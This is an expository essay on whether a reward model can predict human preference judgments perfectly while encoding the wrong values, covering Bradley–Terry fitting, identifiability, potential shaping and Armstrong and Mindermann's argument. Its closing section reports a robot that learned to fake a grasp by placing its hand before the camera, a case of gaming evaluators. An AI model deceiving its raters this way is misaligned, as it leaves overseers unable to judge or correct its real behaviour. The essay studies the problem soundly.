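# Can a reward model predict human judgments perfectly while representing the wrong values?

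## Predicting a judgment and representing a value

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an output a score meant to reflect how good people would judge it to be. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems rely on reward models because nobody knows how to write a rule for helpfulness or tact, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. A developer collects many of these choices, fits a reward model to them, and then trains another model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

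People's choices are evidence of their values, but they are not the values themselves. A reward model is trained to predict which answer a person will pick. Whether it could predict every pick and still have the values wrong depends on the way in which the values are wrong and on what "every pick" covers, which might be a thousand recorded comparisons or all the comparisons anyone could ever make.

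Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment. The relevant sense here is closer to the everyday one. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes values as what people really care about, and preferences as depending on their current understanding of the options. For example, a reader who prefers one of two answers may switch after learning that it contains an error, even though what the reader cares about has not changed.

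### How a reward model is made

Reward models are trained on preference data, which are records of which of two outputs a person preferred. For a language model, each record holds a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is better. But a comparison is only relative, so the chosen response may also be bad.

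The reward model itself usually starts as a pretrained language model, known as its base model. The developer adds a small final layer that turns the network's internal summary of prompt and response into a single number, the reward. To fit these numbers to the records, the developer needs some assumption about how rewards relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that a person prefers output A to output B to be the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

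P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

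For each record, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so a less probable choice gets a larger penalty. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average penalty over all the records.

This penalty does not depend on the reason for a choice. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and picks the one that is cautious and open about uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The record of that choice does not show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or how the same rater would choose between two longer answers. The reward model must still learn some weighting of these qualities from many records that are each as incomplete as this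 one.

To test the fit, developers hold back some comparisons from training and measure pairwise accuracy on them, which is the share in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this measure on a scale from zero to one, with a tie counting as half a success. Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the size of the difference between scores, so a model that scores the preferred output slightly higher does as well as one that scores it much higher.

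Developers then use the scores to train a policy, which is the rule by which an agent or language model chooses what to do or say. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Zhao derives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

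If the reference model has only two possible answers, equally likely, with rewards 2 and 1, then with β at 1 the optimized policy gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. That share rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and to more than 99.99% with β at 0.1. So a reward difference that represents a moderate majority among judges can lead the policy to give the same answer almost every time.

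Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference data. The trained model still has an implicit reward, and the same questions apply to it as to an explicit reward model. This implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it.

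### What "perfect" can mean

In the weakest sense, a reward model predicts human judgments perfectly if it gets every comparison in a test set right. A model that orders all of 1,000 held-out comparisons correctly may still make errors on comparisons of the same kind, since a model that gets one in a thousand wrong would pass such a test about 37% of the time. The result also shows nothing about kinds of comparison that the test set leaves out.

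A stronger standard is to be right on every comparison drawn from the training distribution. This distribution is the source of the data, meaning the kinds of prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the pool of people who judged them. Comparisons from that source are in-distribution, and comparisons from a different one are out-of-distribution. No finite test can prove that a reward model meets this standard, though a large one can make it reasonable to believe. Meeting it still doesn't show how the model will do on comparisons the source never produces. As Zhao notes for prediction in general, a predictor that is flawless on one distribution can be arbitrary on another unless some assumption links the two.

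This gap matters more for reward models than for many other predictors because developers optimize policies against them. Optimization pushes the policy towards whatever outputs score highly. As the policy changes, so do its outputs, and a reward model that was perfect on its training distribution may have to score some that are quite unlike anything the judges saw.

The strongest standard is to predict the human judgment correctly on every possible comparison, including those with responses nobody has written yet, answers far longer than any in the data, and any odd text a policy produces during training. Nobody could check whether a model meets this standard, but it is a useful limiting case because it leaves only the problems that more or better-chosen comparisons could not solve.

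All three standards need some care because people's choices vary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators or between annotators and researchers. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this variation, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would produce it. Each response has a fixed underlying worth. Each annotator sees that worth with some personal bias added and picks the response that then looks better. If the differences between these biases follow the standard logistic distribution, the choices of a randomly chosen annotator follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

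If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, a model that scores A higher predicts 73 of those choices correctly. No score could do better, so perfect accuracy on individual choices is impossible for this pair. The model could instead be required to side with the majority, or to match the choice probabilities. Rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B meet both standards, while rewards of 6 and 1 meet only the first, since they imply that A should win more than 99% of the time.

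Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right, because any score that preserves the order will identify the best response. This seems correct when a developer generates a batch of responses and keeps the top one, but less so when the scores train a policy that stays near a reference model. In that case, the size of the difference between scores affects how often the policy gives each answer, as the example with β showed. So for each of the three scopes (a test set, the training distribution, all possible comparisons), perfect prediction could require either the right order or the right probabilities.

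### What "wrong values" can mean

The most obvious way for a reward model to have the wrong values is to misrank new cases. For example, it might rank all the answers to cooking questions correctly but put the wrong answer first when the question is about a kitchen fire. Here, a correct ranking is one that matches what people would choose if asked.

A reward model can also score answers correctly using features that merely accompany what people care about. A shopper who picks melons by a certain farm's sticker will bring home sweet ones as long as that farm's melons are sweet. The sticker is a confound, meaning that it varies with sweetness and the shopper's experience cannot separate the two. Length can be a confound in written answers. Zhao describes annotators who often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and a reward model that learns to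 predict their choices from length.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call this predicting "the right label but for the wrong reasons". Identifying the wrong reasons requires some account of which differences should count. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a difference as material if it bears on factual correctness, sound reasoning or the explicit requirements of the prompt. It treats length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. This definition will not suit every case, since tone is surely material in a condolence letter.

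Reliance on a confound is a common cause of misranking. When the farm has a bad year, the shopper who relies on its sticker comes home with bad melons. The two faults are still worth distinguishing, because the reliance exists before the shopper makes any mistake, and a test in which sticker and sweetness always go together will not reveal it.

The remaining possibility is that the scores match people's judgments perfectly but the judgments depart from what people value. Drivers may rate the mechanic who tells them the car is fine above the one who finds the worn brake. A model that predicts their ratings without error will then put the reassuring mechanic first, although the drivers care about getting home safely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers train reward models to reflect human approval rather than human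 benefit. People's judgments can depart from their values even when they have all the relevant information. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observes that people have preferences for things that harm them, that some preferences are malicious, and that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so what someone chooses may be a poor guide to what they really want or deserve.

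Not everyone would accept this last kind of wrongness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies and criticizes a prominent approach that defines values in terms of human preferences. If values just are preferences, then a model that captures all of a person's preferences cannot have that person's values wrong, and the malicious or self-harming preference is no counterexample. Even under this definition, judgments and values can still differ, because the judgment someone records may not match their preference. A tired annotator can click on the wrong answer, and a driver who has not heard about the brake can pick the mechanic they would avoid if they were better informed.

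### Which combinations are possible

Putting the meanings side by side shows how much of the original question definitions can settle on their own.

| The model is right on | Could it misrank new cases? | Could its scores rest on accompanying features? | Could it match judgments that depart from values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a test set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| everything from the training distribution | Only outside that distribution | Yes, if the source never separates the features | Yes |
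| every comparison anyone could pose | No | Not if any comparison separates the features | Yes |

A model that is right on every possible comparison cannot misrank a new case, because those comparisons already include it. Its scores also cannot track length instead of completeness, as long as someone could write a long, empty answer and a short, complete one. People would choose the short answer, and a model that scored by length would get that comparison wrong. The network's internal process for reaching the correct order could still differ, much as someone might predict the orbits of planets without knowing the law of gravity. If "values" means only how the model ranks outputs, it seems doubtful that a different process amounts to wrong values, since no comparison would ever reveal it. The question is more serious for anyone who wants to treat the model's inner workings as an account of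 what people care about.

Unlike the other two faults, mistaken judgments are a problem that better prediction does not correct. Wherever the judgments depart from the values, a model that predicts the judgments perfectly must depart from the values too. A reward model can therefore predict human judgments perfectly while representing the wrong values. The open question is whether someone with perfect predictions of people's judgments could work back from them to the values, and what that person would need to know about how people make mistakes.

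If perfect prediction means being perfect on a test set or on the training distribution, definitions rule out very little. A model could meet that standard and still misrank new kinds of cases, or rely on a confound that the data never separate from the value itself. Whether real reward models fail in these ways depends on which features the comparisons separate and on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow several.

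## Reward functions that the same comparisons cannot tell apart

Two reward models might assign different rewards and still both match the probability of every choice people could make. Both would then meet the strictest standard of prediction, and no further comparison could show which was right. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, which depends on what people compare.

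### One prompt and many responses

The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between rewards into a probability, and it also works backwards. If people prefer A to B with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

When people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's reward must be 1 higher than B's. If people prefer A to response C 88% of the time, A's reward must be 2 higher than C's. Setting B's reward at 0 puts A at 1 and C at −1. Adding 100 to all three would not change any prediction. The probabilities therefore determine all the rewards for a prompt, except for a constant that can be added to all of them.

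*ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons determine rewards up to one shared constant if they connect all the items. But people compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. No chain of comparisons connects a recipe to a condolence letter that answers a different prompt, so the comparisons do not determine which should score higher.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A developer choosing the highest-scoring response will pick the same one after adding 100 to all the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this also holds when training keeps the policy close to a reference model. The constant multiplies each response's weight, e^(reward/β), by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the reference model gives two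 responses equal probability and β is 1, the better response gets a 73% share whether the rewards are 3 and 2 or 2 and 1.

If people's choices between responses to a single prompt follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that predicts the right probability for every pair leads to the same policy as the rewards behind those choices. It can still have people's values wrong, but only where their choices depart from their values.

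The constants do matter to a developer who compares scores between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses, as a developer might when selecting training data. The pool held four responses to each of 378 prompts, with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for the other responses to the same prompt. This kept the order of responses within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was in a model trained on pairwise preferences. Such training does not determine the constants, but this model's constants still carried useful information about quality.

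Combining several reward models raises a similar problem. A cautious developer might score each response by its lowest score from any model, but *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this lowest score is meaningless if the models' scores are shifted by different constants. Suppose one model gives A and B scores of 5 and 4, while a second gives them 1 and 2. The lowest scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. To address this, the paper adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

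### Comparing sequences of actions

A robot or a game-playing program collects rewards over many steps, and people may compare complete episodes or short clips. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what we can learn about a reward function from such comparisons. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and chance may affect which state comes next. The reward function assigns a number to each transition, which is a state, an action and the next state. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with a reward n steps ahead multiplied by γ^n, where the discount factor γ is below 1. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with returns in place of single rewards.

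Skalse and colleagues group all possible reward functions by the data they would produce, putting two in the same group only if their data would be exactly the same. They call this grouping an invariance partition. Unlimited data can lead a learner to the right group but not to a particular member of it. This is good enough if the members do not differ in any way that matters for the intended use. For instance, a learner that only needs the best policy can pick any member of a group whose members all have the same best policies.

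Potential shaping, introduced by Ng and colleagues in 1999, is one way to change a reward function without changing its best policies. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In effect, the agent gets extra reward for entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving.

Suppose a delivery robot can get from a depot to a desk in one step by lift, for a reward of 6, or in two steps through a hallway, for rewards of 0 and then 10. With γ at 0.9, the hallway route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better. Now suppose the hallway has a potential of 5, and the depot and the desk have a potential of 0. The reward for entering the hallway becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for going on to the desk becomes 10 − 5 = 5. The hallway route's return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before, and the lift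 route's return is still 6.

Someone who compares only complete routes would make the same choices under both reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from a starting state determine the reward function, except for the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach and any potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. Neither affects the best policy in that environment.

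Comparisons of shorter clips can distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. Under the original rewards, entering the hallway is worth 0, the same as a clip in which nothing happens, so a judge would choose each half the time. Under the shaped rewards, entering the hallway is worth 4.5, and the judge would prefer it 99% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of clips of every length, including zero, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, as long as the learner knows how noisy the judge is. This works because the empty clip has a return of zero by definition, so comparing it with a single step gives the reward for that step, while other comparisons give only a difference. Similarly, a response with a known reward of zero would fix the constant for its prompt. Comparisons with the empty clip are hard to make in practice, because the judge would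 have to decide whether one small movement is better than nothing at all.

### Why a faultless judge reveals less

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who sometimes picks the option with the lower return gives more information than one who never does, because the frequency of the errors shows how far apart two options are, while error-free choices show only their order.

Suppose one reward function gives three outcomes rewards of 0, 3 and 4, and another gives them 0, 3 and 10. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so a faultless judge would make the same choices under either. A noisy judge would choose the best outcome over the middle one 73% of the time under the first function and 99.9% of the time under the second.

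The size of that gap matters when the agent's choices involve risk. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 2 on average under the first set of rewards and 5 under the alternative, so a guaranteed 3 is better than the gamble under the first set but worse under the alternative. A reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy on the outcomes could therefore still make an agent choose wrongly between the gamble and the guaranteed reward.

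Asking people to choose between gambles would solve this. Skalse and colleagues, building on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, show that such choices determine the reward function up to potential shaping, the rewards of unreachable transitions and multiplication by a positive number. Doubling every reward does not change which policy has the highest return, but if training holds the policy close to a reference model, it changes the resulting policy in the same way as halving the penalty weight β.

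The benefit of noise also depends on its form. If a judge picked the better outcome 90% of the time no matter how much better it was, even unlimited choices would show only how the outcomes rank. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that many kinds of noise carry no information about the size of a difference.

A learner that cannot determine the true rewards can still work out how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. Suppose the best of the three outcomes could be worth anything from 3 to 10. An agent that takes the sure 3 could lose up to 2, since the gamble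 might be worth 5. If it takes the gamble, it could lose up to 1.5, since the gamble might be worth only 1.5. By this standard, an agent that must commit to one of them should take the gamble.

### Using the rewards in a changed environment

Developers often learn rewards in one setting, such as a simulation, and use them in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that some kinds of data provide no guarantee that the learned reward will be right in the new setting. Their result covers data that depend only on the average reward of each action. This includes an expert's behavior, which inverse reinforcement learning usually uses to infer rewards. Data of this kind stay the same if reward shifts from one possible result of an action to another without changing the average.

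Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right or on either of the two diagonal squares beside it. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these squares, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse their signs for moves to the left, they match on the average reward for each action on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

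The general theorem is stronger. Whatever average reward we choose for each action in the new environment, some reward function fits all the data from the old environment and also produces the chosen average for every action whose possible results have new probabilities. The proof needs only two linear equations for each action, one for its average in each environment, and they always have a solution when the two sets of probabilities differ. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the environment is enough for the learned reward function to be as wrong as possible.

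This is a worst case, and it can involve quite strange reward functions. Suppose an action has two equally likely results and an average reward of 1, and the new environment changes the odds to 51 to 49. To bring the average down to −1, the rewards would have to be −99 for the likelier result and 101 for the other. A learner with any bias towards moderate rewards would be unlikely to choose them. Skalse and Abate discuss learners that favour simple reward functions, which may do well if the true one is simple too. So the theorem limits what the data alone can guarantee, and in practice much depends on the learner's inductive bias.

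Comparisons of trajectories are less affected by this problem because the judge can see where the agent landed. On the slippery floor, the judge would see straight and diagonal moves separately, and the two reward functions would predict different choices between them. But the comparisons still provide no information about transitions that were impossible in the old environment and become possible in the new one. Another way to remove this ambiguity is to define rewards so that they depend only on the state and the action, which leaves no reward to shift between results. This assumes that people care how an action turns out only because of the states that follow, and Skalse and colleagues warn that assumptions of this type may not be justified.

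Potential shaping doesn't change which route is best when the way actions lead to results changes, but it can when the discount factor changes. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the delivery robot's hallway route is worth 5 under the original rewards, so the lift, at 6, is now better. Under the shaped rewards, the hallway route is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, and the robot would still take it. The two reward functions now lead the robot to take different routes, even though no comparison of complete routes could tell them apart.

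### When an episode can end early

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies comparisons between clips of equal length, without discounting. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the return of every ten-step clip by ten times that constant. The difference in return between any two such clips stays the same, and so do the predicted choices.

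In a maze where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the exit, the best policy is to take the shortest way out. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, each step gives 1 and the best policy is never to leave. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot show which reward function is right. Comparisons of clips with different lengths could, because three steps are worse than one under the original rewards but better under the altered ones. Adding a constant does not change the best policy if all episodes have the same length or never end, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return.

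The problem also appears in practice. Knox and colleagues report that learning from equal-length clips failed catastrophically in simple grid worlds where episodes could end early, with both simulated and human preferences, until they added a fix. A chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt avoids the problem because every episode has one step. But if a developer trained a chatbot to maximize its total score over a conversation, adding a positive constant to each response's score would favor longer conversations, and a negative constant would favor shorter ones.

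Knox and colleagues also question whether people judge clips by adding up rewards. In their example, one car speeds towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scraped car has lost any reward so far, so the sum of rewards favors the car that is about to crash. Most people would presumably prefer the escape. The researchers propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the set of best policies, even if episodes can end early. In a delivery game, regret also predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did. However, the proposal assumes that people can recognize the best action, which is less likely in tasks they do not understand well.

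### What the proofs assume

Most of these results assume that the learner knows the exact probability of each choice, which would take unlimited judgments of every pair. Large reward differences are especially hard to measure. With a difference of 5, people would choose the worse option about 7 times in 1,000, and with a difference of 7, about once in 1,000, so a few dozen judgments would rarely separate the two. Real datasets are finite and may cover only some kinds of comparison, so there is more room for error in practice than in the proofs.

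The learner also needs the right model of how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time, because the two log-odds of 1 add up to 2. A researcher can check this, at least in principle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition: rewards can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

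If people in fact prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training then finds the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit predicts about 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C. This fit ranks the three correctly but gets all three probabilities wrong. A different mix of pairs would give different rewards, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

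*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that a steady habit of favoring familiar formats or concise answers can also pass the cycle test. Passing therefore does not show that the rewards reflect what people care about. A reward model can fit the choices exactly, but it will then rank the worse response first wherever the habit outweighs the differences people noticed. To separate the habit from people's values, the learner would need to know something about how people make mistakes.

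## Perfect prediction of people who make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot work out from a person's choices alone both what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. They assume the easiest case, in which the learner is given the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The learner can then predict every action, so watching for longer would add nothing, and the only remaining task is to explain the actions.

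### One behavior, any reward

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, an explanation of a person's behavior has two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants to take it. A planner p represents everything that affects how the person turns wants into actions, such as skill, bias and forgetfulness. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The two parts fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π.

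Suppose a person in a canteen always picks soup over salad. The sensible explanation is that they prefer soup and know how to get it. Another possible explanation is that they prefer salad but take whatever is nearest the till. The learner can test this second explanation because it can predict what they would pick if the salad were nearest. If they would still pick soup, that particular explanation is wrong.

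Behavior alone can never rule out every wrong pair of planner and reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, we can define a planner p that returns π for every input. Then p(R) = π, so the pair fits the behavior perfectly. For example, if a person always eats soup for lunch, we can still claim that they adore salad, as long as we pair that reward with a planner that produces soup whatever the reward is. Offering the person money to choose salad would not help, because their response is more behavior that a planner can be defined to return.

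The short proof relies on a real limit of behavioral evidence. A planner specifies what a person would do under every possible set of wants, but the person has only one set, and nobody can swap it for another to observe the planner's other outputs. When the learner knows how people choose, as in the results on comparisons, the remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Without that knowledge, every reward function is compatible with the person's behavior.

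Armstrong and Mindermann build three pairs that fit any behavior and that nobody would accept as an account of a person. For the canteen they look like this:

| Pair | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns soup whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

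All three pairs predict soup every time, but their rewards lead to very different behavior in a machine that keeps the reward and tries to maximize it. With the indifferent pair's reward, the machine may serve anything. With the greedy pair's reward, it should do whatever the person would have done, including their mistakes. With the anti-greedy pair's reward, it should serve salad every time.

The greedy pair closely resembles an ordinary reward model, which gives high scores to whatever people pick. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer as the difference in reward grows. A developer who uses it has therefore chosen a planner that never errs in a consistent direction.

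### Why simplicity does not help

One objection is that these explanations are contrived and that a learner should prefer simple ones. Scientists use this rule, known as Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

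Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behavior, so no pair that fits the behavior can be much shorter than the shortest program for it. The three contrived pairs are barely longer than that program. Suppose the program is a million bits long, and that it takes 100 bits either to apply a planner to a reward function or to turn a policy into a greedy pair. Then every pair that fits is at least 999,900 bits long, and the greedy pair is at most 1,000,100, so a search for the simplest explanation could find a pair at most 200 bits shorter than the greedy one.

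Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is much longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this bias is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky asked people for the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. The participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

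This part of the case is a conjecture and is less secure than the proofs. The sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest description of the behavior. If people act on goals through biased reasoning, the shortest program for their behavior might itself contain those goals and biases. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would consist of that program plus a little extra.

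Even so, simplicity would do little to exclude the sensible pair's mirror image, in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses the signs again before using them. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same, and the description is at most a few instructions longer. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a mirror image that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. More observed behavior never changes that ratio, because both pairs predict all of it.

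The number of extra bits depends on the programming language, which is the weak point of the argument from simplicity. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write. The complexity measures of any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann confine their results to "reasonable" languages, which can express steps such as reversing a sign in a few symbols, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A language with a good theory of human psychology built in would make the sensible pair short, but its designer would have supplied the knowledge that simplicity was supposed to provide.

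A developer who infers a reward function has to separate it correctly from the planner, because the developer intends to keep the reward function and discard the planner, so that a machine can pursue the person's aims without repeating the person's mistakes. A physicist who only wants predictions can use any theory that gives the right ones. This difference answers a critic who might object that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where it seems to work well even though a physicist could fit every observation by writing out the whole history of the universe and calling it the initial conditions.

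### What a wrong guess can cost

The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Suppose a machine orders the person's lunch without knowing whether they want soup or salad. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so its regret on one lunch is at most 2. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its average regret is 1 in the worst case. Any other odds make the worst case worse. For example, a machine that orders soup 70% of the time has an average regret of 1.4 if the person loves salad and hates soup.

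So whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result, which also holds for long sequences of actions, from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The machine can't rule out a loss this large, though such a loss may be unlikely.

They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation could establish. They compare this need to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People must already share many such assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree.

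A poker hand from the paper shows how much the inferred values depend on these assumptions. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds are that Alice will almost certainly win, but Bob's confident play suggests she will lose. She calls, so the money will go to the better hand. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust her reading of his manner.

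To infer what Alice wants from other hands, such as one in which she knows Bob's cards, most observers would assume that she acts sensibly when she has full information. This is an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the algorithm in Alice's head could also help. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above half, she seems to want the money. To use this evidence, an observer would need to know what the quantities in her head stand for, which is itself a hard problem.

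### How accurate the assumptions must be

If a developer's assumption about how people err is even slightly wrong, the rewards inferred from their behavior can be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study a learner that infers rewards from behavior using a faulty model of how people choose. They measure its error on a scale from 0, where the inferred rewards rank all policies correctly, to 1, where the ranking is reversed. They prove that for any model in which behavior changes continuously with the rewards, an arbitrarily small discrepancy between the model and real behavior can push the error arbitrarily close to 1.

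This can happen when two options are nearly tied. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.02 in favor of A means that people prefer A to B 50.5% of the time. If a small habit that the model leaves out lowers this to 49.5%, the learner infers a difference of −0.02 and ranks B first. The mistake is minor if people hardly care which they get, but more serious if a developer then optimizes a policy so strongly that it gives B every time.

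In the same paper, Skalse and Abate show that a learner with the wrong discount factor has no guarantee of an error below 0.5, however close its guess. This is because potential shaping can change the best policy when the discount factor changes, as it did for the delivery robot. If the person discounts by 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91, then 0.01 times the potential is left over at each step, and this leftover can be any size because the potential can be. They note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of these worst cases, as long as the true reward stays in the set. They also point out that a learner that misjudges only how noisy a person's choices are will still rank policies correctly.

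People can also err because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If the learner assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can do well by recommending whatever the person chose last. When the person faces the same choice repeatedly, the learner's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But no method can guarantee that it will recover the full reward function. The person's choices may show that the viewer likes thrillers best, but not whether they like comedies almost as much or dislike them strongly.

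Under stronger assumptions, the learner can recover the rewards of all the options, once it fixes their total. It can do this if the noise in the person's choices follows the Bradley–Terry model and the estimates behind those choices approach the truth quickly enough. The result depends on knowing the form of the noise and on people eventually getting things right, so it doesn't apply to raters who make the same mistake every time.

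### Raters who believe something false

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that exploited such a mistake. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, and its reward function came from people's comparisons of short video clips. It learned to hold its hand in front of an object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

A reward model that predicted these evaluators perfectly would have to give the fake grasp a high score. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, one explanation of the verdicts is that the evaluators want a grasp and wrongly believe they are watching one. Another is that they want the hand to look, from this camera, as if it is grasping. Both explanations fit every verdict, and more clips from the same angle would not show which is right. Training makes the problem worse because it tends to favor a fake grasp that is easier than a real one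 and earns the same score.

OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This improved their judgments without changing the method of inference. It is probably the best fix when someone notices the trick and knows how to expose it. There may be no similar aid for evaluating long computer programs or difficult scientific arguments.

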